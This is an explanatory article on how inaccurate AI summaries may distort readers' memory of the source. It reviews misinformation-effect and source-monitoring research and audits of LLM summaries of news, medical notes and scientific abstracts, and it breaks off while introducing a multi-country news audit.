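# How AI summaries can distort what people remember of their sources

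## How people come to believe what a document says

An AI summary is a short account of a longer text, recording or event, written by a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). Whatever it summarizes is the source document. People read AI summaries of reports, news stories, meetings and scientific papers, sometimes alongside the source document and sometimes instead of it. Weeks later, they may have to tell a colleague or a court from memory what the document contained. Part of what they remember may come from the document and part from the summary, and they may be unable to tell which is which.

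Psychologists were studying such mixtures decades before language models could summarise text. Their work rests on the view that remembering is constructive. A person who recalls something from long ago pieces it together from fragments and fills the gaps with assumptions until the story is coherent. According to *Retrieval*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, people tend to imagine instead that retrieving a memory is like pulling a book from a shelf and putting it back unchanged. *The seven sins of memory* (Schacter, 2022), a review of the common types of memory error, treats these errors as by-products of processes that usually serve people well.

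People start constructing a memory while they are still reading or listening. According to *State-Dependent Memory*, what they store already lacks some of what they read or heard and includes things they inferred without noticing. In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell give the example of people who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and who often remembered hearing that he broke it. They had understood the sentence normally, and nobody had misled them, but they later mistook their own inference for something they had heard.

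In a hypothetical example, a health authority tries out a new appointment scheme in five clinics and reports that it cut waiting times in two of them. An AI summary of the report includes the sentence "The scheme cut waiting times." Most readers will take this to mean that the scheme worked in general, which the report does not support, even though the sentence is arguably true of the two clinics.

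### What people keep from a text

Readers remember the general meaning of a text, which psychologists call its gist, longer than its wording. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, analysed an experiment that shows this. One of them, Susan Zimny, had written 18 short texts about routine events such as a trip to the movies. One group of readers took a test straight after reading, and other groups after 40 minutes, two days or four days. The readers had to decide whether they had seen each test sentence before. Some sentences came word for word from the texts, some were paraphrases, some were safe inferences that the texts had left unstated, and others were new.

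If people accept the original sentences more readily than paraphrases, they must remember the wording. If they accept paraphrases more readily than inferences, they remember what the text stated. If they accept inferences more readily than new sentences on the same topic, this shows that they remember the situation the text described. Zimny's readers showed memory for wording only on the immediate test. Their memory for stated content was strong at first and weakened over four days but did not disappear, while their memory for the situation stayed high throughout. After four days, they also needed much less evidence than at first to say they had seen a sentence.

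If a reader of the clinic report forgot in the same pattern, by the end of the week they would firmly remember that the scheme shortened waits but be less sure whether the text had limited the finding to two clinics. The sentence "The scheme cut waiting times" would sound familiar. However, Kintsch and colleagues warn that rates of forgetting depend on the material and the task, and a trip to the movies, unlike an evaluation of clinics, follows a script that every reader already knows.

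The gap between memory for gist and memory for detail widens over a month. Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, had 90 young adults listen to two very short stories and retell them immediately; 87 of them retold the stories by telephone a month later. The average score for gist (a man and a boy ride a bicycle downhill) fell from 9.90 to 5.63 out of 12, while the score for details (the boy is sitting on the handlebars) fell from 6.98 to 1.63. People therefore kept more than half of the gist they had first recalled, but less than a quarter of the details. The gist that people remember can still be wrong, since 25 of the 26 things they "recalled" that were in neither story concerned gist.

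The phrase "in two of the five clinics" is essential to the finding, even though its grammar makes it look like a minor detail. A reader who treats it as minor and forgets it will remember the finding as broader than it was.

There is some evidence that people remember more of a text's exact wording than they realise. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, Kuhbandner (2020) had people read a 32-page book chapter without knowing that a test would follow, then showed them pages either as they had read them or with one unimportant word changed to a synonym. He concluded that readers store lasting memories of exact words without being aware of it. Such memories are of little help to someone checking a summary against what they remember, because people cannot knowingly consult memories they are unaware of.

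What people seem to remember depends heavily on how a researcher tests them, and someone who fails one test may still have the memory. In free recall, people report whatever they can without hints, as the listeners to the bicycle story did. In a recognition test, they pick out what they met earlier from a set that also includes new items, as Zimny's readers did. People usually do better on recognition, because the test shows them the item they are trying to remember. But UCF describes an exception in which people who fail to pick out "Shaw" as a famous author's surname often produce it when they see "George Bernard".

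The choice of test matters a good deal for summaries. Someone who retells the clinic report as "they tried a new system and it helped" has left out the limit but claimed nothing about the other three clinics. A recognition test can check for that false belief directly by including a lure, a false item that researchers add to see whether people accept it as part of the original, such as "Waiting times fell in all five clinics." Saying yes to the lure is a clear error, but the person may be guessing from the gist, without any sense of having read the sentence. Percentages from retelling and recognition tests are not comparable.

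### Later information and its source

Post-event information is anything a person learns about an event or text after first encountering it. Accurate post-event information may improve what the person later reports. When misleading information makes those reports less accurate about the original, psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

Source monitoring is the process of judging where a remembered detail came from. Johnson and Mitchell explain that a memory does not usually come with a label naming its origin, so people infer the origin, quickly and mostly without deliberation, from the memory's features, such as how much visual detail it has, and from their beliefs about what different kinds of memories are like. Mistakes are more common when two sources resemble each other in content or appearance, as a document and its summary do, since both are text on the same subject, often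 read on the same screen. People also rely on plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people deciding that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it suits that newspaper's politics. Similarly, someone who remembers a claim about waiting times may attribute it to the report on waiting times when only the summary made it, an error called source misattribution.

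People sometimes keep relying on a false claim in their reasoning even after they have understood a correction. This is called the continued influence effect. For example, a manager might accept that three of the clinics saw no improvement but still plan as if waits had fallen everywhere.

### How a language model writes a summary

Older summarising programs often worked by extraction, scoring a document's sentences and pasting the highest-scoring ones together. A language model composes new text. Given the document and an instruction to summarise it, the model calculates how likely each word or part of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It adds one of the likely ones to the text so far and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The probabilities depend on both the document and patterns the model learned in training from a vast body of other writing.

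A model using this method often reproduces phrases from the document, but nothing in the method requires each sentence of the summary to match a sentence of the source. That freedom makes summaries readable, but it also lets them depart from the source. A summary can drop a qualification because "The scheme cut waiting times" is shorter than the full finding and just as fluent. It can add a detail because that detail is common in similar reports, such as saying that staff received extra training when the clinic report never mentioned training. It can also change the emphasis while keeping every statement correct, for example by opening with the two successful clinics and leaving the other three to a subordinate clause at the end. How often real systems do these things has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the mechanism alone.

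A simulation of human memory illustrates how additions can arise. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a text-generating network that rebuilt a five-sentence story from a compressed record of its gist. In the story, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job, arrives an hour late and makes a poor impression. In the rebuilt version, she also has trouble finding the office building and gets lost. This plausible but false addition resembles the broken pitcher. However, the simulation doesn't show how often summaries go wrong, because a model that summarises a document has the easier task of writing with the document still available.

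### After the document, before it, or instead of it

What a faulty summary can do to a reader depends on when the reader meets it.

Suppose a manager reads the clinic report on Monday and the summary on Thursday. The summary is then post-event information. If she skimmed the report and never took in "two of the five", the summary fills the gap. If she did take it in, she now has two versions, and may later recall the simpler one and think it came from the report. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene, 2024), a review of eyewitness research, describes both possibilities. It also explains why gist is easy to distort. Someone who remembers only that a thief carried a tool will find a spanner as acceptable as a screwdriver. Similarly, "The scheme helped with waiting times" fits both the report and the summary. The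 manager may give the same wrong answer on Friday whether or not she took in the original detail, but a well-chosen question could still bring it back only if she once stored it.

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from studies in which people see an event, encounter misinformation about it and then try to recall it. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) refers to many hundreds of these studies. The classic ones used accidents and crimes shown on film or in slides, so applying their findings to a written report requires a further inference.

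A manager who reads the summary first comes to the report expecting a success, and such expectations shape what people remember. In a study that Johnson and Mitchell cite, people who had waited briefly in an office later remembered books that were not there, because offices usually have books, and failed to remember a skull that was there. The manager might likewise read the pages on the two improved clinics closely and skip the table for the other three. In that case the summary does not change her memory of the table, because she never forms one. But she reads the report last, and it can correct the impression the summary gave her if she notices that the two conflict.

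Direct evidence on reading beforehand is more limited. In *Video, text, and memory*, Demaree, Lim and colleagues (2026) showed 649 people two-minute videos and gave them a text to read either before or after watching. The text described a neutral or disturbing sequel to the video. In one neutral version, two quarrelling people came to an understanding, while in the disturbing version one murdered the other. The researchers tested memory the same day, a day later or a week later, and found the greatest loss with the disturbing text. This supports the idea that a separate account can harm memory of the original. But the texts did not contradict anything in the videos, and a sequel about a murder is quite different from a bland sentence about waiting times.

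A manager who reads the summary instead of the report has no memory of the report to distort. She may remember the summary perfectly and still have a false belief about what the report says. Psychologists have good reason to distinguish such false beliefs from false memories, in which people report remembering something that was not in the original. Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, make a related point with the case of a person with Alzheimer's disease who correctly remembers an event from 30 years ago but believes that it happened yesterday.

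Counting beliefs as memories can greatly inflate estimates of false memory. Schacter recounts an experiment in which Shaw and Porter used social pressure and visualisation to persuade students that they had committed a crime as adolescents. Shaw and Porter counted 70% of the students as having a false memory. Wade and colleagues then rescored the answers and found that only about 25 to 30% had reported anything like remembering the crime. Most of the others had accepted the suggestion as true and speculated about what might have happened. A person who trusts a summary of a report they haven't read does much the same, though with far better reason, since most of what people know about documents comes second-hand.

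Over time, a belief can turn into a memory. Until he was about 15, the psychologist Jean Piaget could picture a man trying to snatch him from his pram, and the scratches on his nurse's face as she fought the man off. Then the nurse confessed that she had made the story up. According to UCF, Piaget had heard the story as a child and turned it into a visual memory. In a milder case, the manager might discuss the clinic scheme in several meetings and wrongly become sure that she once read the report.

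Researchers need to ask people whether they remember an event or only believe it happened, because a true-or-false question doesn't separate the two groups. Schacter describes a survey in which Murphy and colleagues showed more than 3,000 people a mixture of real and fabricated news stories before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. People could answer that they remembered the story, that they remembered the event but not the coverage, or that they only believed the event had happened, among other options. For the fabricated stories, 48% chose one of the two "remember" answers, and 63% said they either remembered or believed.

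## Experiments on misleading information given after an event

Laboratory research on post-event information grew rapidly with experiments that used films of car crashes. In the early 1970s Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of Washington, investigated whether the wording of a question could change what a witness later reported. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students short films of accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other gave an average estimate of about 41 miles an hour, compared with 34 for "hit" and 32 for "contacted".

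Somebody who can't decide between 30 and 40 may take the verb as a hint and answer 40, without any change in memory. To test whether the verb also affected memory, Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, in which 150 people watched the same film. Fifty then answered the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question, and 50 no question about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, they all said whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none. Sixteen people in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group that had no speed question. Loftus and Palmer proposed that the film and the question had merged into a single memory of a worse accident, in which broken glass would be likely. Still, 34 of the 50 people in the "smashed" group correctly said they had seen none.

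Other researchers have had trouble repeating the speed result. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, list several attempts that found no effect of the verb, and others that found one only in unfamiliar settings or only among young teenagers. They suspected that the earlier attempts had failed because participants had not written an account of the accident before estimating the speed, as Loftus and Palmer's had. They restored that step, tested 1,204 people across their experiments, and still found no overall difference, even between "smashed" and "contacted". But they asked all their questions in one sitting, so they did not test whether the verb affects what people say about broken glass a week later.

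### The stop sign and the yield sign

Much of the later research builds on a different set of experiments. *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports them, and they involved 1,242 people, including a pilot group. In the first main experiment, 195 students watched 30 colour slides, for about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun drives up to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. Immediately afterwards, they answered 20 questions. Question 17 was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. It named either the sign the student had seen or the other one, so the false detail was an incidental assumption in a question about another car.

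The students then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated story before picking the slide they had seen from each of several pairs. 75% chose correctly when the question had named the right sign, compared with 41% when it had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

The gap of 34 points overstates the harm, because the students in the first group had received a helpful reminder. The last experiment in the series offers a fairer comparison and is also the closest to someone reading a summary. Eighty people watched slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description of it, supposedly written by someone who had been given much more time to look at the slides. The description got some details wrong, such as mentioning a shovel leaning against a tree where the slide had shown skis, and left others out. People chose the right slide 70.8% of the time when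 the description left the detail out and 55.3% of the time when it got the detail wrong. Loftus, Miller and Burns thought the loss was smaller than with the traffic signs partly because shovels vary, so a reader who had imagined one kind could reject a slide showing another.

Another experiment, with 648 students, tested the effect of asking the misleading question later. Some students answered the questionnaire right after the slides and others just before the final test, which took place after 20 minutes, a day, two days or a week. Averaged over those intervals, 46% of misled students chose the right sign when the false detail had come early, and 31.5% did so when it had come late. Students who met the false detail early did very badly if the test followed soon, but were close to chance after a week, presumably because they had forgotten both the sign and the suggestion. Students who met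 it late did worse the longer the delay after the slides. They were also more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, whereas participants overall were more confident when right.

A manager who reads a report in March and an AI summary of it the night before a meeting in April would be at greater risk of misremembering the report. But the experiment doesn't show which of two intervals matters. A late questionnaire comes long after the slides, when memory of the sign has weakened, and just before the test, when the suggestion is fresh. Loftus, Miller and Burns acknowledged that a better design would have varied the two intervals separately. They explained that this would have required nearly three times as many students, when colleagues were already complaining that they were using up the department's supply of student participants.

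Research on memory for prose gives another reason for caution about written documents. Loftus, Miller and Burns report that Dooling and Christiaansen found the reverse pattern, with misleading information distorting memory more when it came before the delay than after it. That information was the name of a famous person, about whom readers already knew a great deal, while a traffic sign is an incidental detail. Neither team could explain why this difference should reverse the result.

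The basic finding was recently replicated. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Loftus, repeated the delay experiment online with an accident filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a second session, participants read statements from a supposed fellow witness. Those who read about the wrong sign reported the right one less often than those who read about no sign.

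### Did the suggestion damage the memory?

Loftus argued in those years that new information alters the old memory, so that a person who had remembered a stop sign now remembers a yield sign. Other psychologists called this overwriting. The 1978 paper was less definite. Loftus, Miller and Burns wrote that the old and new information might both survive and compete, and that their data could not settle the matter. No experiment can prove overwriting, because the original memory might still survive without anyone having found the cue that would bring it back.

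Both explanations assume that the person stored the sign in memory. To check this, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed the slides to another 90 people and had them fill in details on a sketch of the scene. Overall, 45% drew the correct sign. Some sketches included a car at the junction, which drew attention to the right spot. Among people given those sketches, 60% of those who had seen the stop sign drew it, and 52% of those who had seen the yield sign did. The researchers took this as evidence that at least half of the viewers had stored the sign. Some of the rest may have stored it without drawing it, but many may never have stored it.

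In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the usual experiment would produce a misinformation effect even if misleading information never harmed memory, because some viewers don't remember the original detail anyway. Suppose that 40 out of 100 viewers remember a stop sign and 60 don't. If nobody misleads them, the 60 guess between a stop sign and a yield sign, and 30 guess right, so the group scores 70%. Now suppose that all 100 read about a yield sign. The 40 who remember the stop sign still choose it. Of the other 60, half remember reading about a yield sign and choose that. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 are right. The group scores 55%, even though nobody has forgotten the stop sign because of what they read.

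McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this problem by removing the suggested item from the test. In their experiments, people saw slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair in an office with, for example, a hammer. Some then read a narrative that called the tool a screwdriver, while others read one that called it just a tool. In the final test, everyone chose between a hammer and a wrench that nobody had seen or read about. People who never noticed the hammer had to guess, whether or not they had read about a screwdriver. Misled people should therefore score worse than the others only if the suggestion destroyed or blocked some memories of the hammer.

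| Out of 100 people | Remember the original | Choose the suggestion | Guess (half are right) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Misled, usual test | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Misled, modified test, no memory harmed | 40 | not offered | 60 | 70 |
| Misled, modified test, 10 memories lost | 30 | not offered | 70 | 65 |

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the modified test. Ten people have lost the memory, but five of them guess right anyway, so the score drops by only five points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

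McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with this test and found no significant difference between misled people and the others in any of them. On average, misled people got 71.5% correct and the others 74.5%. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence that misleading information impairs memory for the original event.

Over the following years, some researchers found a difference with the modified test and others did not. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) pooled 44 comparisons. Overall, misled people scored 71.7% and the others 75.8%, a difference too consistent to put down to chance, although 30 of the comparisons had shown no significant effect when first reported and so had seemed to support McCloskey and Zaragoza.

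The four-point gap shows only half of the damage, because people who don't remember a detail can still guess it correctly. If people either remember a detail or guess, as in the worked example, a score of 75.8% means that about 52 people in 100 remembered it, and a score of 71.7% means that about 43 did. On that assumption, about one in six of the people who would otherwise have remembered the detail didn't because of the misleading information. The true figure may be lower, because all 14 of the significant results came from five publications, and Payne and colleagues suspected that researchers had been reluctant to publish results in which misled people did better. In one later study with the modified test, misled people scored as well as the others but took longer to give both right and wrong answers, a sign of interference that a count of correct answers doesn't detect.

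The loss also depended on timing. In the comparisons that Payne and colleagues list, the gap averaged about seven points when the test came at least a day after the event, and less than three when everything took place in a single session. Delay may not be the only reason, because researchers who plan to test people a week later tend to make the material easier to remember, for instance by showing each slide for five seconds instead of a third of a second. People who had not been misled scored higher in the delayed studies than in the single-session ones, so participants in the delayed studies had more memories to lose.

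*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, found larger effects in studies where people who had not been misled were more accurate. McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation, taken alone, predicts the opposite, because people who remember little are the ones free to adopt the suggestion. This evidence is suggestive at best, since any study whose comparison group happens to do well will also show a bigger gap. On average, misled people scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation below the others, which would put a typical misled person below roughly 77% of people who had not been misled. But the results varied so much between studies that the authors doubt the misinformation effect is a single phenomenon and suggest treating it as a group of related ones.

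### Going along with the suggestion

Some misled people may remember both versions and report the suggested one because they think it is more likely to be right, or because they think the experimenter wants it. To check for this, Loftus, Miller and Burns told 90 students after the sign test what the study was about, then asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, only two then correctly said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. Some of the others may also have remembered both signs but wanted to stand by their first answer.

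Wiechert and colleagues ran a stricter test. They offered four options instead of two and had people bet points on their answers according to their confidence, so that they would lose points by going along with a statement they didn't believe. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so what researchers have been calling the misinformation effect is only partly a decision about what to report.

The distinction matters for working out what a reader of a summary has lost. A manager who remembers "two of the five clinics" but assumes that the summary must be right still has her memory intact, and can give the correct figure if a colleague asks what the report itself said. But if nobody at a meeting asks, she will tell her colleagues that the scheme worked.

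### Mistaking one source for another

A person can also answer wrongly when both memories are intact and they aren't trying to please anyone. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay described this possibility in an influential 1993 review of source monitoring. On their account, a misled person may remember the yield sign because they read about it, then mistake that memory for a memory of the slides. The person may still have a memory of the stop sign too, but if the yield sign comes to mind first and seems right, they have little reason to search their memory further.

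If this explanation is right, people should confuse similar sources more easily. Shah and Knott (2023), in *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details*, point out that people create some of this similarity themselves. While reading about an event, they may picture it again or go over it in their minds, which gives the suggested detail some of the visual quality of the real one. Errors should also increase with delay, because clues about the source fade with time.

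Most of the classic experiments presented an event in pictures and a misleading suggestion in words. A person could in principle tell the two apart by asking whether they could picture the sign or only remembered a sentence about it. A reader of a report and its summary can't do that, because both are text. If the source-monitoring account is right, people should confuse a summary with its source more often than they confuse a written suggestion with slides of a car crash. Researchers have only begun to test this prediction with AI summaries.

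However, delay doesn't always strengthen the effect of misleading information. Shah and Knott showed 48 people photographs of an assault, a cemetery and a restaurant, then included false details in a questionnaire about them. Ten minutes later, the false details had distorted people's memories of all three. After a week, the effect remained for the assault but had disappeared for the cemetery and the restaurant. Evaluations of appointment schemes are presumably more like the restaurant photographs. In this experiment, as in the early-questionnaire condition with the traffic signs, people saw the misleading information soon after the original and had time to forget it.

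In *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, Sharma, Spearing and colleagues (2024) introduced their misleading information as a "summary". They showed 243 people online a film of a fatal car crash, just under three minutes long, and then played them a spoken account of about 300 words. For each person, the account got six details wrong, repeated six correctly and left six out. Different people heard different versions, so every detail was misleading for some, accurate for others and missing for the rest. A few unusually hard questions therefore could not have produced the result.

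They analysed each answer separately and expressed the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When people answered in their own words, the odds were 2.35 times as high for details the summary had left out as for details it had got wrong. On true-or-false questions the ratio was 2.39. The statistical model implies that a typical participant answering in their own words would be right about 42% of the time after hearing a detail described wrongly, 63% after hearing nothing about it, and 74% after hearing it repeated correctly, so an odds ratio of 2.35 does not mean that people were right 2.35 times as often. The accurate parts of the summary therefore helped people's memory, and the inaccurate parts harmed it. However, a true-or-false question about the suggested detail has the same weakness that McCloskey and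 Zaragoza found in the usual test, and we can't tell from these figures whether people had lost the original detail or never had it.

Sharma and colleagues also asked people where each detail had come from. When people had heard a false detail in the summary, they correctly traced it to the summary alone 22% of the time and said it had been in both the summary and the film 33% of the time. Hardly anyone placed it in the film alone. People also chose "both" 19% of the time for false details they had never heard, and often chose it for true details that had been only in the film. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many people treated "both" as the safe answer. Only the difference between 33% and 19% is good evidence that hearing the false detail led people to misattribute it to the film.

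### Evidence from brain scans

If the original and the suggestion leave separate memories, brain activity might show both. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people watched 22 minutes of a burglary film without sound and then listened to a synopsis that got some details wrong, such as whether the burglars tied a rope to an umbrella or a bucket. People therefore only saw the original details and only heard the false ones. They took the final test in a scanner that measured activity across the brain. The more their visual regions became active again as they answered, the less often they chose the false details. Greater reactivation of their auditory regions was associated with choosing the false details more often.

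This is what we would expect if people can retrieve either source and answer from whichever they retrieve. But it's a correlation, and doesn't show that the memory of the original was still there in the cases where people answered wrongly. The method would also be hard to apply to a report and a written summary, because people read both, so there would be no separate auditory signal to look for.

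Shao and colleagues, another team that included Loftus, studied the question more directly in 2023. They compared patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for remembering events, while people saw the original event, received the misleading version and took the test. When people gave false answers, the pattern for the misleading version competed with the pattern for the original. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the two versions leave separate memory traces, rather than the new information rewriting a single memory.

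Wiechert and colleagues reached a different view in an experiment where people received the misleading information before seeing the accident. If people report whichever version is more active in memory, a false detail should cause some errors whether it comes before or after the event. If it works by overwriting or blocking an earlier memory, it should have no effect when it comes first, because there is no earlier memory to overwrite or block. They found no misinformation effect, which fits both overwriting and blocking. Because a blocked memory still exists, the result doesn't rule out the separate traces that Shao and colleagues describe. Wiechert and colleagues also caution that the order itself might explain the result. People may, for instance, give more weight to whatever they learned last.

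### Noticing the conflict

In all of these experiments, some misled people gave the right answer, partly because they noticed something was wrong. In 1986 Tousignant, Hall and Loftus proposed that a person's recollection is more likely to change if they do not immediately notice a conflict between the new information and their memory of the original. They called this principle discrepancy detection. They found that people who read the misleading account more slowly were less likely to accept its false details later, presumably because they had more time to compare each sentence with what they remembered.

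On this view, obvious errors should be easier to resist, and there is evidence that they are. In *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, O'Donnell and Chan (2025) set out to repeat a 1979 study in which Loftus found that people who read a blatant contradiction of what they had seen were not susceptible to it. An AI summary that said the scheme had made waiting times worse would probably alarm anyone who had read the report. "The scheme cut waiting times" is much harder to catch because it matches most of what the reader remembers and differs from the report only by leaving out a limit.

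The principle also helps to explain why misinformation had a larger effect in the traffic-sign experiments when it came late. In their history of the field, Loftus and colleagues suggest that people accept a false detail more readily after a long interval because a weakened memory gives them less to compare it with. The same reasoning applies to people who paid little attention to the original event. Brassil and colleagues report that people generally accept more misinformation when something divided their attention during the event or when the scene was visually crowded.

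Noticing a conflict may also help by leaving a memory of where the false detail came from. Karanian and colleagues cite a scanning study by Okado and Stark, who measured brain activity while people looked at the misleading version. Activity in several regions, including some involved in memory and in handling conflict, was higher for details that people later got right than for those they got wrong. Okado and Stark thought that people who spotted a discrepancy stored the false detail together with its source, which would make it easier to reject later. Warnings may encourage people to compare the two versions in this way.

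Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza in which people watched a film of a burglary and a police chase and were then given false details either once or three times. Three exposures misled them more than one, and the effect was strongest when the repetitions came in different forms, such as speech and text. An error in a summary can easily be repeated in different forms if someone pastes the summary into an email, reads it out in a meeting and copies it into the minutes.

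People who notice a conflict between their memory and a later account sometimes accept the account anyway. In 1989, Loftus and Hoffman described how a witness who remembers a stop sign might read an account that mentions a yield sign and conclude that they were mistaken. Whether this is sensible depends on which is more likely to be right. The readers of the false description of the skis had been told that its writer had looked at the slides for much longer than they had. Similarly, a manager might trust a summary over her own memory because the program had the whole report available when it wrote the summary, while she has only what she remembers from Monday.

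## How AI summaries differ from the texts they summarise

Whether the manager is right to trust a summary over her own memory depends on how often summaries are wrong and in what ways. To find out, researchers compare AI output with its source and record the differences. These audits have covered news answers, scientific papers, medical notes and, in work by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, videos. They don't test what readers remember.

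### Six kinds of departure

An AI summary can include invented details, which have no basis in the source. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two out of three commercial scribes recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations, although no doctor can perform one by telephone. The scribes had rewritten the patient's history as if the doctor had examined the patient.

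An AI summary can replace a detail in the source with a wrong one. A change in the law banned the sale and supply of disposable vapes, but Google's assistant Gemini answered that it would be illegal to buy them. This example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit of AI answers about the news by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.

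An omission leaves out something the reader needs. In the same audit, Microsoft's Copilot described the recovery of the sunken superyacht Bayesian without mentioning that a diver's death during the preparations had seriously delayed the work. A lost qualification is an omission that makes a claim sound firmer or broader than it was. After an earthquake in Myanmar, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini wrote that the Survey had estimated the death toll could exceed 10,000, but left out the probability.

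An over-general conclusion extends a finding to people, times or circumstances that the source did not cover. One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Peters and Chin-Yee report in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) that the model Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the dose, the 26-week period or the comparison with a placebo.

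A summary can mislead by changing the emphasis of its source, even if every statement in it is true. When a Czech broadcaster asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them. Emphasis can also depend on where information appears in the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of product reviews and news resembled the beginning of the source more than the middle or the end. The difference was small, with summaries favouring the beginning by 5% or more in fewer than 8% of cases.

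These categories overlap. "The scheme cut waiting times" both omits a qualification and overgeneralises, so two auditors could classify it differently.

### Conclusions broader than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Two coders looked for three features in how each text stated its results. The first was a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a qualifier such as "many" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective". The second was the present tense, because "lowered the risk" describes the people in a study, while "lowers the risk" suggests that the result holds generally. The third was a recommendation, such as advising a treatment instead of reporting how patients responded to it. The coders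 classed a text's conclusion as "generalised" if it had any of these features. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the first two.

Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already had a generalised conclusion, but only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts did. All ten models summarised the medical abstracts. The table shows how many of their summaries had a generalised conclusion, first after a plain request and then after a request that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means the study did not test that combination.

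| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Newer versions mostly did worse than older ones from the same developer, with ChatGPT-4.5 the main exception. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. They list ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that did, though it produced only one more generalised conclusion than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41 compared with 40).

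Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is similar to how people who try not to think of a pink elephant can't stop thinking of one, but they did not test this explanation. Telling a model to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to zero, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chat websites don't let users change it.

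Peters and Chin-Yee also compared expert and AI summaries of 100 full medical articles. The experts had written theirs for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and the AI summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The expert summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones. Summaries by university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might have compared less well with the AI summaries.

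These rates probably overstate how many summaries would leave a reader with a different belief, because a change of tense is enough to count as over-generalising. For the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a cautious abstract equals the number that changed the past tense to the present in every condition. In one summary, the finding that coffee "did not" lead to significantly more premature heartbeats became "does not". Zimny's readers remembered wording only on the immediate test, so few people are likely to remember a verb's tense a week later, and some would make the same change themselves. Losing the dose and the 26 weeks from the dulaglutide trial is more serious. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims.

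### News answers in 18 countries

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each came with a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact.

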